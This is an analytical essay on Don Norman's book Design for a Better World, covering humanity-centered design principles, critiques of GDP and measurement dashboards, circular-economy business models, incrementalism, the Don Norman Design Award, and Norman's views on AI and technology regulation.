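# Don Norman's Design for a Better World and humanity-centered design

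## Norman's diagnosis of a designed world measured in money

*Design for a Better World: Meaningful, Sustainable, Humanity Centered* is a book by Don Norman, an American cognitive scientist and writer on design. MIT Press published it in March 2023. Norman helped to found human-centered design, in which designers work from the needs and abilities of a product's users and test repeatedly. In the book he asks designers to practise what he calls humanity-centered design, which extends their concern to all people, other living things and the environment, considers the long term, and involves communities in the work. His case rests on the claim that people designed the arrangements they live under, came to judge them by money, and can redesign them.

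### Norman and his reasons for writing

Norman came to design from engineering. He told Debbie Millman, host of the podcast *Design Matters*, that as a student he had wanted to build an intelligent machine. The University of Pennsylvania had no computer science for him to study, so he studied psychology instead. *Don Norman Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a doctorate in mathematical psychology from 1962 and election to the National Academy of Engineering in 2011.

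After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Norman joined a group that had to explain why the operators had made such bad errors. He told Heuer (2024), in *Don Norman on humanity-centered design*, that the group concluded the operators had done their best in a plant laid out almost as if to cause mistakes. In 1993 he went to Apple as its first user experience architect and later became a vice president there. He told Sheppard, in *Don Norman designs a better world*, that his best-known book, *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988), had sold about a million copies.

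Norman was 87 when he talked to Millman about the new book. He said his earlier books had made things easier to use, but that this would not change the world. He was thinking about the climate, the pandemic and the protests over race and sex discrimination. He also remembered Victor Papanek, who opened *Design for the Real World* (1971) by claiming that very few professions do more harm than design. In 2021 Norman won a medal for design education, and when he went to London to collect it, the Design Museum was holding an exhibition called Waste Age. He spent three days there and three more with the Ellen MacArthur Foundation, which campaigns for a circular economy (one that repairs and reuses materials or returns them to nature).

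Norman told Heuer that the problems and their solutions were well known, but that very few people were using the solutions. "The problem is human behavior," he said. But he told Millman that when students ask him what the solutions are, he answers that he does not know. The two remarks are consistent if the known solutions are technical ones, such as repairable products and renewable power, and what he does not know is how to get people to adopt them. On that reading, the known solutions are the easier part, since he also thinks behavior is the hardest issue of all.

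Norman's *Design for a Better World* has 38 chapters in six parts. The first part is about artificiality. In the next three, Norman calls for a world that is meaningful, sustainable and humanity centered, and the last two cover human behavior and action. In the sixth chapter, *Overview of the DBW book* (2023), he writes that he has no room to cover discrimination, the failures of government or the use of technology to spy on people. He does discuss how finance dominates governments and companies but says he will not discuss how to counter it, which is a large omission in a book whose complaint is largely about money.

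### Artificial, and so open to change

Norman begins his argument in the first chapter, *Almost Everything Artificial Has Been Designed* (2023), with the view from a window in San Diego. He finds people's work nearly everywhere in what seems to be a natural landscape. Builders levelled the yard out of hills and ravines. Mission Bay was wetland and marsh before people made it an aquatic park. The border with Mexico, in the distance, is an arbitrary line. Gophers count as pests only because people prefer a lawn.

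Norman uses "artificial" to mean made by people, so the word covers money, laws, social classes and countries as well as houses. People in turn grow up inside these arrangements and take their habits from them.

People come to forget that other people made the systems they live under. Norman cites Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, who looked back in surprise at how most Indians had accepted their low rank under British rule as part of the natural order. Path dependence makes the forgetting worse. Earlier decisions limit or steer the choices available now, so each generation inherits fewer options and sees no alternative to them. Norman is still hopeful, because people can change what people have made. He tells users who struggle with a machine that the fault lies in bad design and not in them, and he now says the same about the state of the world.

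Norman's conclusion needs more support than he gives it. The fact that people made something shows that it could have been different, but not that anyone now has the power to change it, or what changing it would take. The view from Norman's own window is a good counterexample. Engineers remade the natural wetland there, but the border, which is purely a convention, would be far harder to move.

Some of the things on Norman's list were also not designed in the ordinary sense of the word. He borrows from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson the idea of schismogenesis, in which neighbouring groups exaggerate small differences until they become real divisions. If prejudice develops this way, nobody designed or planned it, and it is unclear what redesigning it would involve.

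Still, Norman's argument has some value, because people who see economic growth as a law of nature will not look for other goals, and he gives them a reason to look.

In *Design for a Better World*, Norman calls artificiality both good and bad news. The bad news is that people have lived with these designs for so long that change seems first inconceivable and then frightening. A sustainable economy may also require sacrifices now for benefits that seem distant and insubstantial. Some people resist because they are selfish or fear losing wealth or power, but Norman grants that some have legitimate reasons.

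Above all, Norman thinks people are good at responding to calamities and bad at preventing them, because they can't see a calamity before it happens. Infectious disease doctors knew a pandemic was coming, he told Millman, and nobody paid attention. Persuasion helps less than one would hope. Norman compares it to dieting, where people agree that they should stop eating something, can explain why, and keep eating it. He advises taking small steps, each with some benefit that people can see, until they are committed to the whole change.

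"Human behavior" here includes a dieter's lapse, a manufacturer's interest in selling a replacement and the voting rule of a climate conference, and no single remedy treats all of them. When Norman discusses specific cases, he often proposes a change of rules. For example, all 194 parties to the UN climate meetings must approve every statement, which he blames for empty wording. He would split the text into modules, publish how each country voted on each one, and pass a module at some threshold such as 60 percent. No one would have to become more far-sighted, but countries with a veto would have to give it up, and Norman's account is least developed on this point. Millman raised the difficulty with him, pointing out that those who gained from the historical path see little reason to leave it and that, by the book's own account, a seatbelt law took more than half a century. Norman replied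 that climate disasters are now visible enough for people to start taking them seriously, but added that he wished there were a better solution.

### Design as a way of selling things

Norman also criticizes his own field, writing that the modern design profession grew up as a tool for selling the products of the Industrial Revolution. Wedgwood, the British pottery firm, hired artists to put pretty patterns on its plates, and he thinks designers have served industry in much the same way since. Companies pay them to raise sales, and design schools teach them craft and the history of design but little about business, politics or other cultures. The result is attractive goods that nobody can repair.

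When Heuer asked whether designers are to blame, Norman said that they are at the heart of many of the world's problems but are "victims as well", because they sit in the middle of companies and do what their employers ask. Both can be true, since a person can help cause a harm without having the training to foresee it or the authority to stop it. But this excuse is weaker for senior designers than for junior ones, and weaker for anyone who has read Papanek, who gave his warning half a century before Norman's book.

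The argument is weaker where Norman shifts between two meanings of "design". He blames humanity's mess on design by everyone who ever devised a law or a currency, and says explicitly that he does not mean today's professionals. But when he says that design can get humanity out, he is talking largely about the profession, whose education and role he wants to redefine. The harm done by the inventors of money is not evidence that industrial designers can repair it. Norman's separate reason for trusting designers is that they study people and work where people, technology and policy meet. He also admits that they usually lack knowledge of the specific subject and seldom reach the top of a company. He guessed that large companies had perhaps 20 chief design officers when he spoke to Heuer, and hundreds when he spoke to Millman.

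### Money as the measure of everything

Measures are among the artificial things Norman criticizes most harshly in the book. His main target is gross domestic product (GDP), the money value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period. He tends to mix together several objections to GDP and similar measures.

One of Norman's criticisms is that GDP counts economic activity whether or not it does any good. He told Millman that it includes "negative as well as positive things". Cleaning up an oil spill adds to GDP just as building a school does. Profit and stock market indexes have a related fault, since a firm's profit leaves out externalities, which are costs, such as pollution, that fall on people other than the buyer and seller. Traders can also profit from price shifts that last a fraction of a second and have no bearing on anyone's welfare.

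Norman also objects to relying on any single number. A country may have excellent schools and poor hospitals, and one figure hides both facts. He makes the same complaint about IQ, which reduces a complicated set of abilities to one score.

Norman also objects to using money to measure things that are not about money, such as the value of a human life. His example is cost-benefit analysis, in which analysts put a price on a project's good and bad effects and compare the totals. He says it reinforces inequity. An invented case shows how it could. One flood wall would protect a hundred houses worth $1 million each, and another would protect a hundred houses worth $100,000 each. If analysts count only the damage avoided, the first wall has ten times the benefit, although it keeps the same number of families dry. Analysts can correct for this by giving more weight to benefits for poorer people,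 so the objection applies more to a common way of doing the analysis than to the method itself.

His last objection is about meaning, the theme of the book's second part. Norman uses "meaningful" for what people can understand and also for what they care about, such as an out-of-focus family photograph that matters deeply to its owner. He thinks an economic index that baffles even the professionals who use it has no such meaning, or none beyond frustration. He makes the same criticism of climate scientists who warn of a 1.8-degree temperature rise to people whose weather changes by more than that every day.

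But the two senses do not always coincide. Those 1.8 degrees matter enormously whether or not the public understands them, and GDP has lasted partly because it is so simple, with a higher figure taken to be better.

Norman's diagnosis rests on his disagreement with the idea that only measurable things count. As an engineering student, he learned that if you cannot measure something, you do not understand it. He traced the saying to the physicist Lord Kelvin and found that Kelvin had limited it to the physical sciences. A ball thrown twice in the same way follows the same path, but if a person is thrown twice, the second time will be very different.

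Norman is not quite clear about how far he would go. In *Overview of the DBW book* he wants governments and companies to "stop using" GDP, profit and stock indexes as measures. Yet in a passage from the book quoted in Thinking on Paper's *Don Norman*, he calls GDP, consumer prices and unemployment figures "clearly important" and objects only that they miss what citizens value. The milder view is easier to defend, since a finance ministry that stopped tracking output would have trouble forecasting its tax revenue. It also dates back to at least 1934. According to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*, Simon Kuznets, the economist who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, told Congress that year that such figures could scarcely show a nation's welfare.

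### Dashboards, and a worked example

Norman would measure wellness, health, education, security and happiness instead of money. Psychologists already have scales for things that physical instruments can't measure, and he wants governments to use them. Officials could also rank problems by urgency without giving each one a number, though he concedes that a rigorous ranking may depend on precise measurements. He would use stories to show what the figures mean in people's lives.

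Norman proposes dashboards that show several separate indicators side by side, modeled on the dashboard of a car. In a passage on Goodreads' *Design for a Better World Quotes*, he explains that a driver needs a few critical facts at a glance. A head of government would likewise see a handful of indicators. Each indicator would have a more detailed dashboard behind it for the specialists who deal with that problem, and those dashboards would have more detailed ones behind them.

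For example, two imaginary countries, Arden and Brill, have equal populations and GDP. The figures in parentheses are scores from 0 to 100 for each indicator. Life expectancy scores 0 at 50 years and 100 at 75 years, and air pollution scores 0 at 40 micrograms and 100 at none.

| Indicator (invented data) | Arden | Brill |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Healthy life expectancy | 71 years (84) | 64 years (56) |
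| Children with basic reading and mathematics | 70% (70) | 88% (88) |
| People who feel safe walking alone after dark | 58% (58) | 81% (81) |
| Fine particles in city air, micrograms per cubic metre | 8 (80) | 24 (40) |

The two countries have the same GDP. The dashboard shows that Arden should worry about its schools and streets, and Brill about its health and air. An official in Brill could open the health dashboard and check whether lung disease accounts for the missing years of life. Norman mostly intends the dashboard to direct attention, and it plainly does that better than GDP alone.

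Arden and Brill each lead on two of the four measures, so which country is doing better depends on how the measures are weighted. Averaging the four scores puts Arden ahead, 73 to 66. Counting education and safety double puts Brill ahead, 72 to 70, and the data provide no basis for choosing between the two weightings.

Brill's government faces the same choice at home even without a league table, which Norman could fairly say nobody needs because each government only has to know where its own troubles lie. Suppose it can afford either cleaner power stations or its present school budget. The dashboard shows how each option would affect each indicator, but somebody still has to weigh children's reading against clean air. Ranking the problems by urgency requires the same judgement, and moving stories don't settle it, because one can be told about an asthmatic child and another about a child who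 cannot read.

Economists have a sharper version of this worry. Market prices are one set of weights, and a flawed one. Skeptic's *The Measure of the Wealth of Nations* objects that the makers of multidimensional poverty indices largely ignore prices without making clear what trade-offs they use instead, and it finds no grounds for thinking those weights are any better. A dashboard assigns no weights, so the minister has to weigh the measures, and that weighing may be harder to see.

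### Measures beyond GDP in 2026

The United Nations has since run into the same difficulty. In May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed the independent High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, chaired by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig, to recommend a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. The group's report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), published on 7 May, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, close to half of them taken from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The dashboard includes nearly all the measures Norman favours: healthy life expectancy, basic reading and mathematics, homicide and the sense of safety, and life satisfaction. It also covers loneliness, trust, the wealth share of the richest 1 percent and the state of natural assets, among others. The group would keep GDP and publish the new measures beside it.

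The experts acknowledge in the report that a dashboard cannot clearly show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another worsens. They also consider it a strength of GDP that it is a single figure, easy to communicate and compare, which is close to the opposite of Norman's view. They therefore recommended developing a small number of headline indicators to go with the dashboard, but after long deliberation they could not agree on one.

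They did describe two candidates. The simpler one takes household disposable income per person and raises it if a country is more equal than a fixed reference level, or lowers it if the country is less equal. For example, one could multiply income by (1 − G)/(1 − R), where G is the country's Gini index (0 for perfect equality, 1 if one person has everything) and R is the reference level. With R at 0.4, an income of $20,000 would count as about $23,300 in a country with a Gini of 0.3, and as about $16,700 in one with a Gini of 0.5. The broader candidate also lowers the figure for poor results in health, the environment and perhaps other areas. Norman would presumably object to both, because they start from income and correct it, which keeps money as the common scale for everything else.

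The experts found some fault with every way of choosing the weights. Equal weights, as in the UN's Human Development Index, are transparent but essentially arbitrary. Weights from experts or public consultations depend on who gets heard, and it is hard to find out what trade-offs people would really accept. Veenhoven (2026), in *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards*, proposes avoiding the problem by making people's own sense of how well their lives are going the headline indicator, since it already reflects the combined effect of their conditions. If Brill's citizens turned out to be more satisfied than Arden's, Brill would rank higher despite its dirty air. This approach has the merit of asking the people concerned, but it leaves out people not yet born and harms that the living have not noticed.

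Norman expected new measures to cost no more than today's after the one-time expense of switching. The UN experts' account of the data makes this look optimistic. Many countries do not regularly run the surveys needed to measure trust, safety and life satisfaction, and figures for several indicators arrive two to four years late, while GDP comes out every quarter. Some governments have started anyway. According to United Nations (2026) updates, Mexico has mapped 21 of the 31 indicators, and the UK tracks 59 well-being indicators of its own through the Green Book, its Treasury's guide to judging public spending.

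The decision now lies with the member states. A paper sent to them on 4 September, after more than 160 submissions, reported that views were still divided over whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single composite index. Talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia, with a roadmap leading to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

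## From human-centered to humanity-centered design

Better measures would help a government find its problems, but someone still has to design the remedies. Norman gives those designers a revised list of principles in chapter 22 and has posted it online as *Humanity-Centered versus Human-Centered Design* (2023). He dates the term "human-centered" to the late 1980s, when designers thought mainly about the individuals who would use a product.

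| | Human-centered design | Humanity-centered design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solve the root problem, which is often different from the one presented | Unchanged |
| 2 | Focus on the people | Focus on the entire ecosystem: people, all living things and the physical environment |
| 3 | Take a systems view, since most complications come from parts that depend on one another | Take a long-term systems view, since much of the worst damage shows only after years or decades |
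| 4 | Keep testing and refining until the design meets the needs of the people it is for | Unchanged in substance |
| 5 | No equivalent | Design with the community and, as far as possible, support designs by the community |

Norman describes the move to humanity-centered design as one new principle and slight changes to the second and third, but the change to the second is more than slight. A dam may power a town and wipe out the fish below it. A designer who focuses on the people knows to favor the town, while one who focuses on the ecosystem has to weigh the town against the fish, and the list contains no guidance on how to do that.

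Principle 4 has a gap as well. In the online text, designers still test their work only against the concerns of its intended users, so a team could follow the principle exactly and never check the river. The printed book reportedly adds ecosystems to this sentence, which fixes the wording, but effects on ecosystems are still hard to test. Fish can't give feedback on a prototype, so somebody has to count them, possibly for years. And if the worst damage takes decades to appear, as Norman writes in principle 3, no ordinary round of testing will catch it. Designers would need forecasts, or products that they can still change after the sale.

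### Norman's earlier attack on human-centered design

Norman had criticized human-centered design before, in *Human-Centered Design Considered Harmful* (2005), a column for the magazine *Interactions*. He complained that designers had come to accept the approach without thinking about it. He preferred what he called activity-centered design, in which the designer starts from what people are doing. An activity is a set of related tasks. For example, communicating by mobile phone is an activity that includes the tasks of looking up a number, dialing, taking notes and checking a calendar. A team that studies each screen separately can make every screen clear and still leave the whole sequence awkward.

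His evidence came mostly from history. Nobody ran systematic user studies for the controls of a car. Early builders tried tillers and rods until the present arrangement evolved, which people all over the world now learn. The violin takes years to master and injures many of its players, who put up with this because they can understand how the strings make the sound. Norman also thought designers listened to users too much. Companies that granted every request ended up with bloated software, and sometimes a product needed a "design dictator" to overrule users. He gave Apple as an example.

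Norman's examples favour his case because they are things that survived, such as the violin. Many awkward inventions must have disappeared because nobody would learn to use them. Norman partly admitted this when he warned that his precepts were dangerous and that most designers didn't understand enough to ignore the rules safely.

In the *Interactions* column, Norman worried that a product tailored to one group may be worse for others, a concern that anticipates the book. But he seems to have been thinking more of other users than of people living beside a mine. He has also nearly reversed his position on listening to people. In 2005 he wanted designers to overrule users, and now he wants them to help communities carry out their own designs. He could defend both positions, since a phone's menus need consistency and a village's water supply needs the village's consent, but the second is not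 a continuation of the first.

In *21st Century Design for Societal Problems*, an essay from about 2019, Norman already wanted local people to do the designing while experts coached them. He still called his principles human-centered, but they covered everyone a project affects, as well as feedback that might take decades to arrive. Most of the humanity-centered principles therefore predate the name. The main changes were to add the rest of the living world and to make community design a principle in its own right.

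That makes it odd that Norman told Heuer in 2024 that the four old principles "are wrong", since the book accepts their basic framework and expands it. He then added, more mildly, that the principles might still be the best way to make something for millions of people, but that they left out sustainability. "Incomplete" would fit both the book and this milder remark. His concession about mass-market products is harder to explain than the word "wrong", because goods sold by the million account for much of the mining and electronic waste he complains about. If the old principles are still best for those goods, the new ones would not apply where they would do the most good. Perhaps he meant only that the old methods still make a mass-market product easy to use.

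### A phone from the mine to the dump

In a passage quoted by Thinking on Paper, Norman calls the twentieth century "the age of waste" and says design is a major source of the problem.

A team can follow the human-centered principles and still design a product that becomes waste within a few years. Suppose the team watches people use their phones, learns that the batteries run out by evening, and tests a larger battery with them, glued in place to keep the phone thin. Users are delighted. Three years later the battery is fading, a replacement costs almost as much as the phone is worth, and the owner buys a new phone.

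Under the wider principle 2, the team would also have looked at the mine and the factory. Damage there is an externality, a harm the company doesn't pay for. In an invented example, a phone sells for $600 and the mining for it does $30 of harm to nearby fisheries and health. Cleaner metal would add $10 to the cost of the phone and cut the harm to $5. Society as a whole would be $15 better off, but the company would lose $10 on each phone unless buyers agreed to pay more. *Overview of the DBW book* describes "externalities" as a convenient label that leaves nobody responsible. That roughly fits the company's accounts, which omit the harm, but it is unfair to economists, who often use the word when arguing that polluters should pay.

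Following Principle 1, Norman argues that collecting and recycling old phones to keep them out of landfill treats the symptom. In *How not to waste waste*, he told the chemical company BASF that manufacturers deliberately make smartphones to last no more than a couple of years, and that designers often join recyclable materials in ways that make them impossible to separate. A phone's design therefore determines how much of it can be recovered. Norman also writes that to recycle properly, a person would have to be a materials scientist and know what the local plant can handle.

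Norman's own counterexample is the aluminum drinks can, which is easy to recycle. Designers also learned to make it thinner, which works because the liquid inside presses outward and keeps the metal taut. Manufacturers, transporters and retailers worked with them on the improvements. Recycling can work well if people plan for it before they make the object. Norman offered this analysis of waste to BASF as an application of human-centered design, which is another reason to doubt that the old principles were simply wrong.

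Norman's remedy is the circular economy, ideally one that uses only biological materials. Nobody can yet build a phone that way, so a circular economy for phones means keeping the parts in use. The team could replace glue with screws, sell spare batteries, let owners upgrade the camera, and take back old phones for their components. Repair comes before recycling because it keeps the phone in use, while recycling recovers only some of the metals.

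The long-term view in principle 3 complicates this. Suppose a million people each replace their phone every two years, so factories make 500,000 phones a year. If a sturdier phone lasted four years and people kept it that long, factories would make half as many. If each one took 20 percent more material, total material use would still fall by 40 percent. But if people kept buying a new phone every two years, material use would rise by 20 percent. The designer controls how long the phone can last but has much less influence over how long people keep it.

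Under principle 4, testing would now include giving broken phones to owners and repair shops to see whether they can fix them. Principle 5 is the hardest to apply. A phone's community includes miners, assembly workers, owners and the people who take apart discarded electronics. They live thousands of miles apart and want different things. If people buy fewer phones, a miner may be safer but may also lose their job. Norman admits that even fairly small communities will not fully agree, and his principle makes most sense for a village or a neighbourhood, where the people concerned can at least meet.

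### Selling flight hours instead of engines

Norman raises the objection an executive would make, that "my sales will go down" if the company makes things that last and are easy to repair. In the interview with Heuer, he warned designers that complaining to executives achieves nothing. Executives want solutions, and the circular economy is only a concept until someone has worked out how to implement it, what it costs and how the company will stay in business.

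Norman's answer is to sell the use of a product as a service. He says Rolls-Royce and General Electric now sell flight hours and service options instead of engines for large planes. If an airline pays by the hour and the manufacturer pays for repairs, breakdowns cost the manufacturer money, so it profits from making engines durable, even though durability used to threaten its sales.

The same idea applies to a phone over six years, again with invented figures. An ordinary phone costs $400 to make and lasts two years. A durable one costs $500 to make and needs $120 of repairs.

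| | Customer pays | Manufacturer spends | Manufacturer keeps | Phones made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary phones at $600 each | $1,800 | $1,200 | $600 | 3 |
| One durable phone at $700, repaired at a local shop | $820 | $500 | $200 | 1 |
| One durable phone rented at $20 a month, repairs included | $1,440 | $620 | $820 | 1 |

The executive is right about the second row, where profit falls by two thirds. Renting solves the problem, and the customer still pays $360 less than before. The manufacturer could in principle get a similar result by charging much more for the durable phone, but buyers can't tell in a shop whether a phone will last six years, and many couldn't pay for six years of use upfront. A rental contract avoids both problems.

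The rental profit depends on customers being content with the same phone for six years. If enough of them would pay extra for the latest model every year, the company could use the same contract to replace phones faster than before. Airlines do not replace engines just because they look dated. They also seldom drop or lose them, and the manufacturer can keep track of each one. Norman's example shows that a company can profit from making things last, but an engine is about as favourable a case as he could have chosen.

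### Small steps, led by the people affected

Nobody has the authority over a region's health or water that a phone company has over its own designers, and Norman thinks that grand plans to improve such things usually go wrong. In *21st Century Design for Societal Problems* he partly blames specialists, who understand the subject but recommend long, expensive programmes that ignore local culture and abilities. Local people know the place and have often started on the problem already, but they tend to treat symptoms and lack the resources to study the whole system. Large projects are also hard to alter once under way, and they face objections from people who lose by them and changes of government before they are finished.

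Norman wants local people to design the solutions, with specialists as coaches. One of his examples is LAUNCH, a cancer project in Appalachian Kentucky whose partners included the US National Cancer Institute and his own Design Lab at the University of California, San Diego. The community health workers were the local experts, and a doctor from the University of Kentucky's cancer center was one of the specialists. In the book, Norman tells designers to gain people's trust and resist the temptation to decide what is good for them.

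Norman divides a large problem into many small, separable projects and lets the results of each inform the next, which he calls incremental modular design. He applies the same idea to diplomacy when he proposes splitting UN climate texts into modules and voting on each. He takes the incremental part from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, whose 1959 paper on "muddling through" he cites with approval, as Dhebar (2024) notes in a review of the book. In Lindblom's account, administrators compare a few practical options close to what they already do and adjust, rather than designing policy afresh. According to Texas Politics, in *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, Lindblom liked this approach because it is quicker than a full analysis and ends up serving the goals of a broad enough range of people.

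Norman calls his version opportunistic incrementalism. Lindblom thought people could agree on the next step without agreeing on where it should lead, but Norman wants experts to analyse the entire system and determine the goal first. Then they wait for an opportunity to take a small step towards it. Each success makes the next step easier to win, and the steps are small enough that people can learn from a failure without it doing much harm.

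A goal keeps a project from drifting, but it also gives the most important decision to the experts, which is hard to reconcile with principle 5. Specialists might conclude that smoking is the root of a county's cancer problem, while the residents want a clinic closer to home. Principle 1 supports the specialists' choice, while principle 5 supports the residents'. Norman could reply that the residents will support a clinic and that anti-smoking work can start there. That would often be sensible, but he does not say in the essay who decides if the two sides still disagree.

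Some projects cannot be divided into small steps. Lindblom allowed for exceptions, writing in 1979, in a passage quoted in *Skilled Muddling* (2024), that incrementalists believe in turning away from the method "only rarely". Norman lists cases online in *Power of Incrementalism*, under the heading "When Incrementalism Fails". One is the Central Arizona Project, which carries water across the desert. Construction began in 1973, took 20 years and cost more than $4 billion. Norman notes that the article he links to treats the project as a great success. The canal could deliver no water until it reached its first customers, so a short trial stretch would have been useless. Norman also lists a failed attempt to develop a lawnmower engine in small increments.

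The list also includes a failed fish project in Turkana, Kenya, though this example supports Norman's view. Aid workers blamed poor consultation and a herding way of life that did not suit fishing, among other things. Norman offers no rule there for telling in advance whether a project will turn out like the canal or the fish project. A reasonable test is whether each piece would be worth having if the next one never came. A replaceable phone battery passes this test, but a national scheme for taking back old phones probably fails, because it needs collection points all over the country before enough phones come in to pay for it.

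### The Don Norman Design Award

Supporters of these ideas set up the Don Norman Design Award as a nonprofit in 2023, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Don Norman Design Award*. It honours educational programmes and project teams whose members are early in their careers, whatever their ages. The award's 2024 rules require projects to serve one of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Applicants must compare the community before and after their work, preferably with an independent assessment, and the organisers promise to view honest accounts of failure favourably. They also accept other frameworks similar in spirit to Norman's.

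The organisers reported more than 130 submissions from 26 countries in the award's first year (*Award Recipients to be Recognized at DNDA Summit in San Diego*, 2024). The winners included a model of palliative care for a tribal settlement in India and community kitchens in Brazilian favelas. The first summit took place in San Diego on 14 and 15 November 2024. The second, from 19 to 21 November 2025, was the first outside the United States. Its host, Singapore Polytechnic (2025), put attendance at more than 1,000 people from 10 countries. The organisers planned a third for 14 to 17 November 2026 in Mysore, India, and extended the final deadline for applications to 30 September, according to a notice from the Ghanaian university KNUST (2026).

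Soil Trust, a Hong Kong project that won a "Promising" award in 2024, takes the ecosystem seriously. According to the award's profile, *Soil Trust*, ethnic minority mothers, design students and families worked on a farm each week in return for training and a share of the harvest. They returned kitchen scraps from a downtown hotel to the soil. PolyU (2025), the university behind the project, identifies the method as bokashi, in which microbes ferment food waste without air. This is a small-scale circular economy, and volunteers were running a field trial of the compost's effects on soil and crops. But neither the profile nor the university's announcements give figures for how much waste the project handled or how much the soil changed. Hong Kong sent about 3,300 tonnes of food waste to landfill every day in 2022 (PolyU, 2024). A hypothetical 100 kilograms a day from the hotel would be 0.003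 percent of that total.

Gadhbo Bachpan ("Carving Childhood") won a Don Norman Design Award in 2025. The EduWeave Foundation, an Indian education charity, worked with the state government to improve Raipur district's public childcare centres, or anganwadis. *Indian Education Innovators Sweep Key Categories at Don Norman Design Awards 2025*, an article in The Hans India, reports that the project grew from 61 pilot centres to all 1,945 in the district and reached nearly 62,400 children. The share of children who were "school-ready" rose from about 3.4 percent to 75.8 percent in the first phase.

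The project does well on several of Norman's principles. EduWeave retrained the staff, which addresses something closer to a root cause than extra lessons later would. It began small, and its director says it designed the work with staff and families and that supervisors now use mentoring tools instead of checklists. The long-term result will be unknown until the children have spent some years at school. The project does not address the wider ecosystem, and the award's rules are looser than the book in this respect because they let a team win by serving a goal such as education alone.

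The rise in school-readiness is too large to accept without more evidence. If the children's underlying scores follow a bell curve with the same spread before and after, a jump from 3.4 to 75.8 percent is a gain of about 2.5 standard deviations. Involve Learning Solutions, another 2025 winner, claims a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations for its peer teaching. Small children also become readier for school as they get older, and staff who have just learned what assessors look for may score more generously. The award's before-and-after rule can't separate these effects from the project's, and The Hans India mentions no comparison group. EduWeave could have tested children of the same age in some of the 1,884 centres that were still waiting while the pilot ran, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the new methods.

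## What the book says about AI and the governance of technology

In chapter 6 of *Design for a Better World*, Norman leaves out surveillance and national law. Changing either is harder than starting a village project, which can go ahead once a district government agrees to it. He does not discuss how companies use technology to spy on people and hold their attention, or how governments, police agencies and political parties use it to steer behavior. He writes "I don't talk about that" after describing how democracies reach stalemate or weaken a bill with so many compromises that it ends up powerless.

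These gaps affect what Norman can say about AI. He thinks its main danger is unintelligent use, but a police force can also do harm by using face recognition intelligently to follow the government's critics. He had come closer to the subject by September 2024, when he complained to Heuer about "systems that are addictive" and demand attention all the time.

### Regulation and treaties

Norman's view of governing technology starts from the principle that machines should be "the servants of people", but he thinks people now serve machines. In an earlier essay, *People-Centered (Not Tech-Driven) Design*, Norman (2018) wrote that companies automate what they can and leave people the rest, such as hours of data entry or watching a road. People do these tasks badly, and investigators then blame human error. When they attribute 90 percent of accidents to it, he suspects that the design is at fault.

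A designer can usefully ask who does the work that any machine leaves undone, but this question gives a government too little guidance because people want different things. For example, software that schedules shifts by the hour may serve a shop owner very well but the staff very badly.

Norman is more specific about regulation. He said in McKinsey's *Author Talks* in 2023 that a circular economy may need some government rules, mainly so companies that spend money to do good aren't at a disadvantage. In the earlier phone example, cleaner metal added $10 to the cost of each phone. If the law makes every manufacturer buy the cleaner metal, no rival can avoid that $10 and undercut the responsible company.

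Norman was talking about waste, but his argument also applies to AI. A developer that holds back a model for three months of testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Requiring both to test would remove that disadvantage. The requirement would have to cover everyone who sells in the same market, including foreign companies, and someone would have to check the tests.

Norman proposes letting countries vote on climate treaties module by module to get around stalemate, though he sets aside stalemate in legislatures. He leaves open the threshold for approval, which greatly affects how many countries must agree. Sixty percent of all 194 parties is 117 countries, but if only 120 vote, a simple majority is 61.

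Voting on each part separately can also break up a bargain. Suppose 45 of 100 countries want deeper emission cuts but don't want to pay climate aid, 45 want the aid but not the cuts, and 10 want both. Each part gets 55 votes, which is enough for a simple majority but not if 60 percent is required. Both parts would then fail, even if all 100 countries would have accepted the two as one deal.

A vote also wouldn't bind the countries that lost it, since countries choose which treaties to join. China, the United States and India produce about half of the world's carbon dioxide, so a module could win 191 votes and leave half of emissions untouched. Norman is counting on the published votes, which might lead citizens to press their governments to change. That should work best where citizens can vote a government out. The parties work by consensus because they have never agreed on a voting rule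 for these decisions, and they would presumably need consensus to adopt one.

### The gorilla

Norman discusses AI in chapter 35 of *DBW*, after sensors, exoskeletons and digital money. The book appeared about four months after ChatGPT, and he writes about AI in general. He considers how threatening AI is and answers that the main threat is "unintelligent use of technology—any technology."

Norman compares AI to a gorilla. Wild gorillas are peaceful and eat plants, and a person who approaches them quietly will enjoy the meeting. In the same way, AI need not be a threat if people approach, design and implement it intelligently. They should understand the people who will interact with it, and aim to enhance what those people do instead of replacing them.

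The comparison is odd because nobody manufactures gorillas or makes money by releasing as many as possible. Also, unlike a tourist, who can stay away from the gorilla, a job applicant whose CV a program rejects never chose to deal with that program.

The bigger difficulty is that it is unclear what "use" covers. Norman seems to include everything that designers and companies do, since he goes straight on to criticize developers. That makes the claim safer but nearly empty, because almost any accident is then unintelligent use by somebody. If he means only what users do, he is blaming the people he has defended since Three Mile Island.

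### What developers would have to do

Norman argues that technologists are proud of their technical skill but overlook equity, bias and whether people stay in control. He doesn't think they are malicious. He calls these matters a separate specialty, outside most teams' expertise, and concludes that every team of technologists should include social scientists.

In *03 Don Norman*, a Product Powwow podcast released in September 2024, Norman described a phone-based system that a group at his university built for women who have trouble breastfeeding. A woman photographs her breasts, and the software suggests treatment at home or tells her to see a doctor. Norman said such a system must be cautious and send people to a doctor whenever there is doubt. He also said even 80 percent accuracy in phone diagnosis would help dramatically.

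Invented figures for two versions show why caution and accuracy can conflict. Each version serves 1,000 women, of whom 100 need a doctor.

| | Women sent to a doctor | Serious cases missed | Women given correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious version | 395 | 5 | 69.5% |
| Bolder version | 160 | 40 | 86% |

The bolder version is right more often but misses eight times as many serious cases. A team that looked only at accuracy would release it. A social scientist might ask who is harmed by the missed cases, whether they are mostly women with darker skin, and whether a worried mother can reach a nurse whatever the phone tells her.

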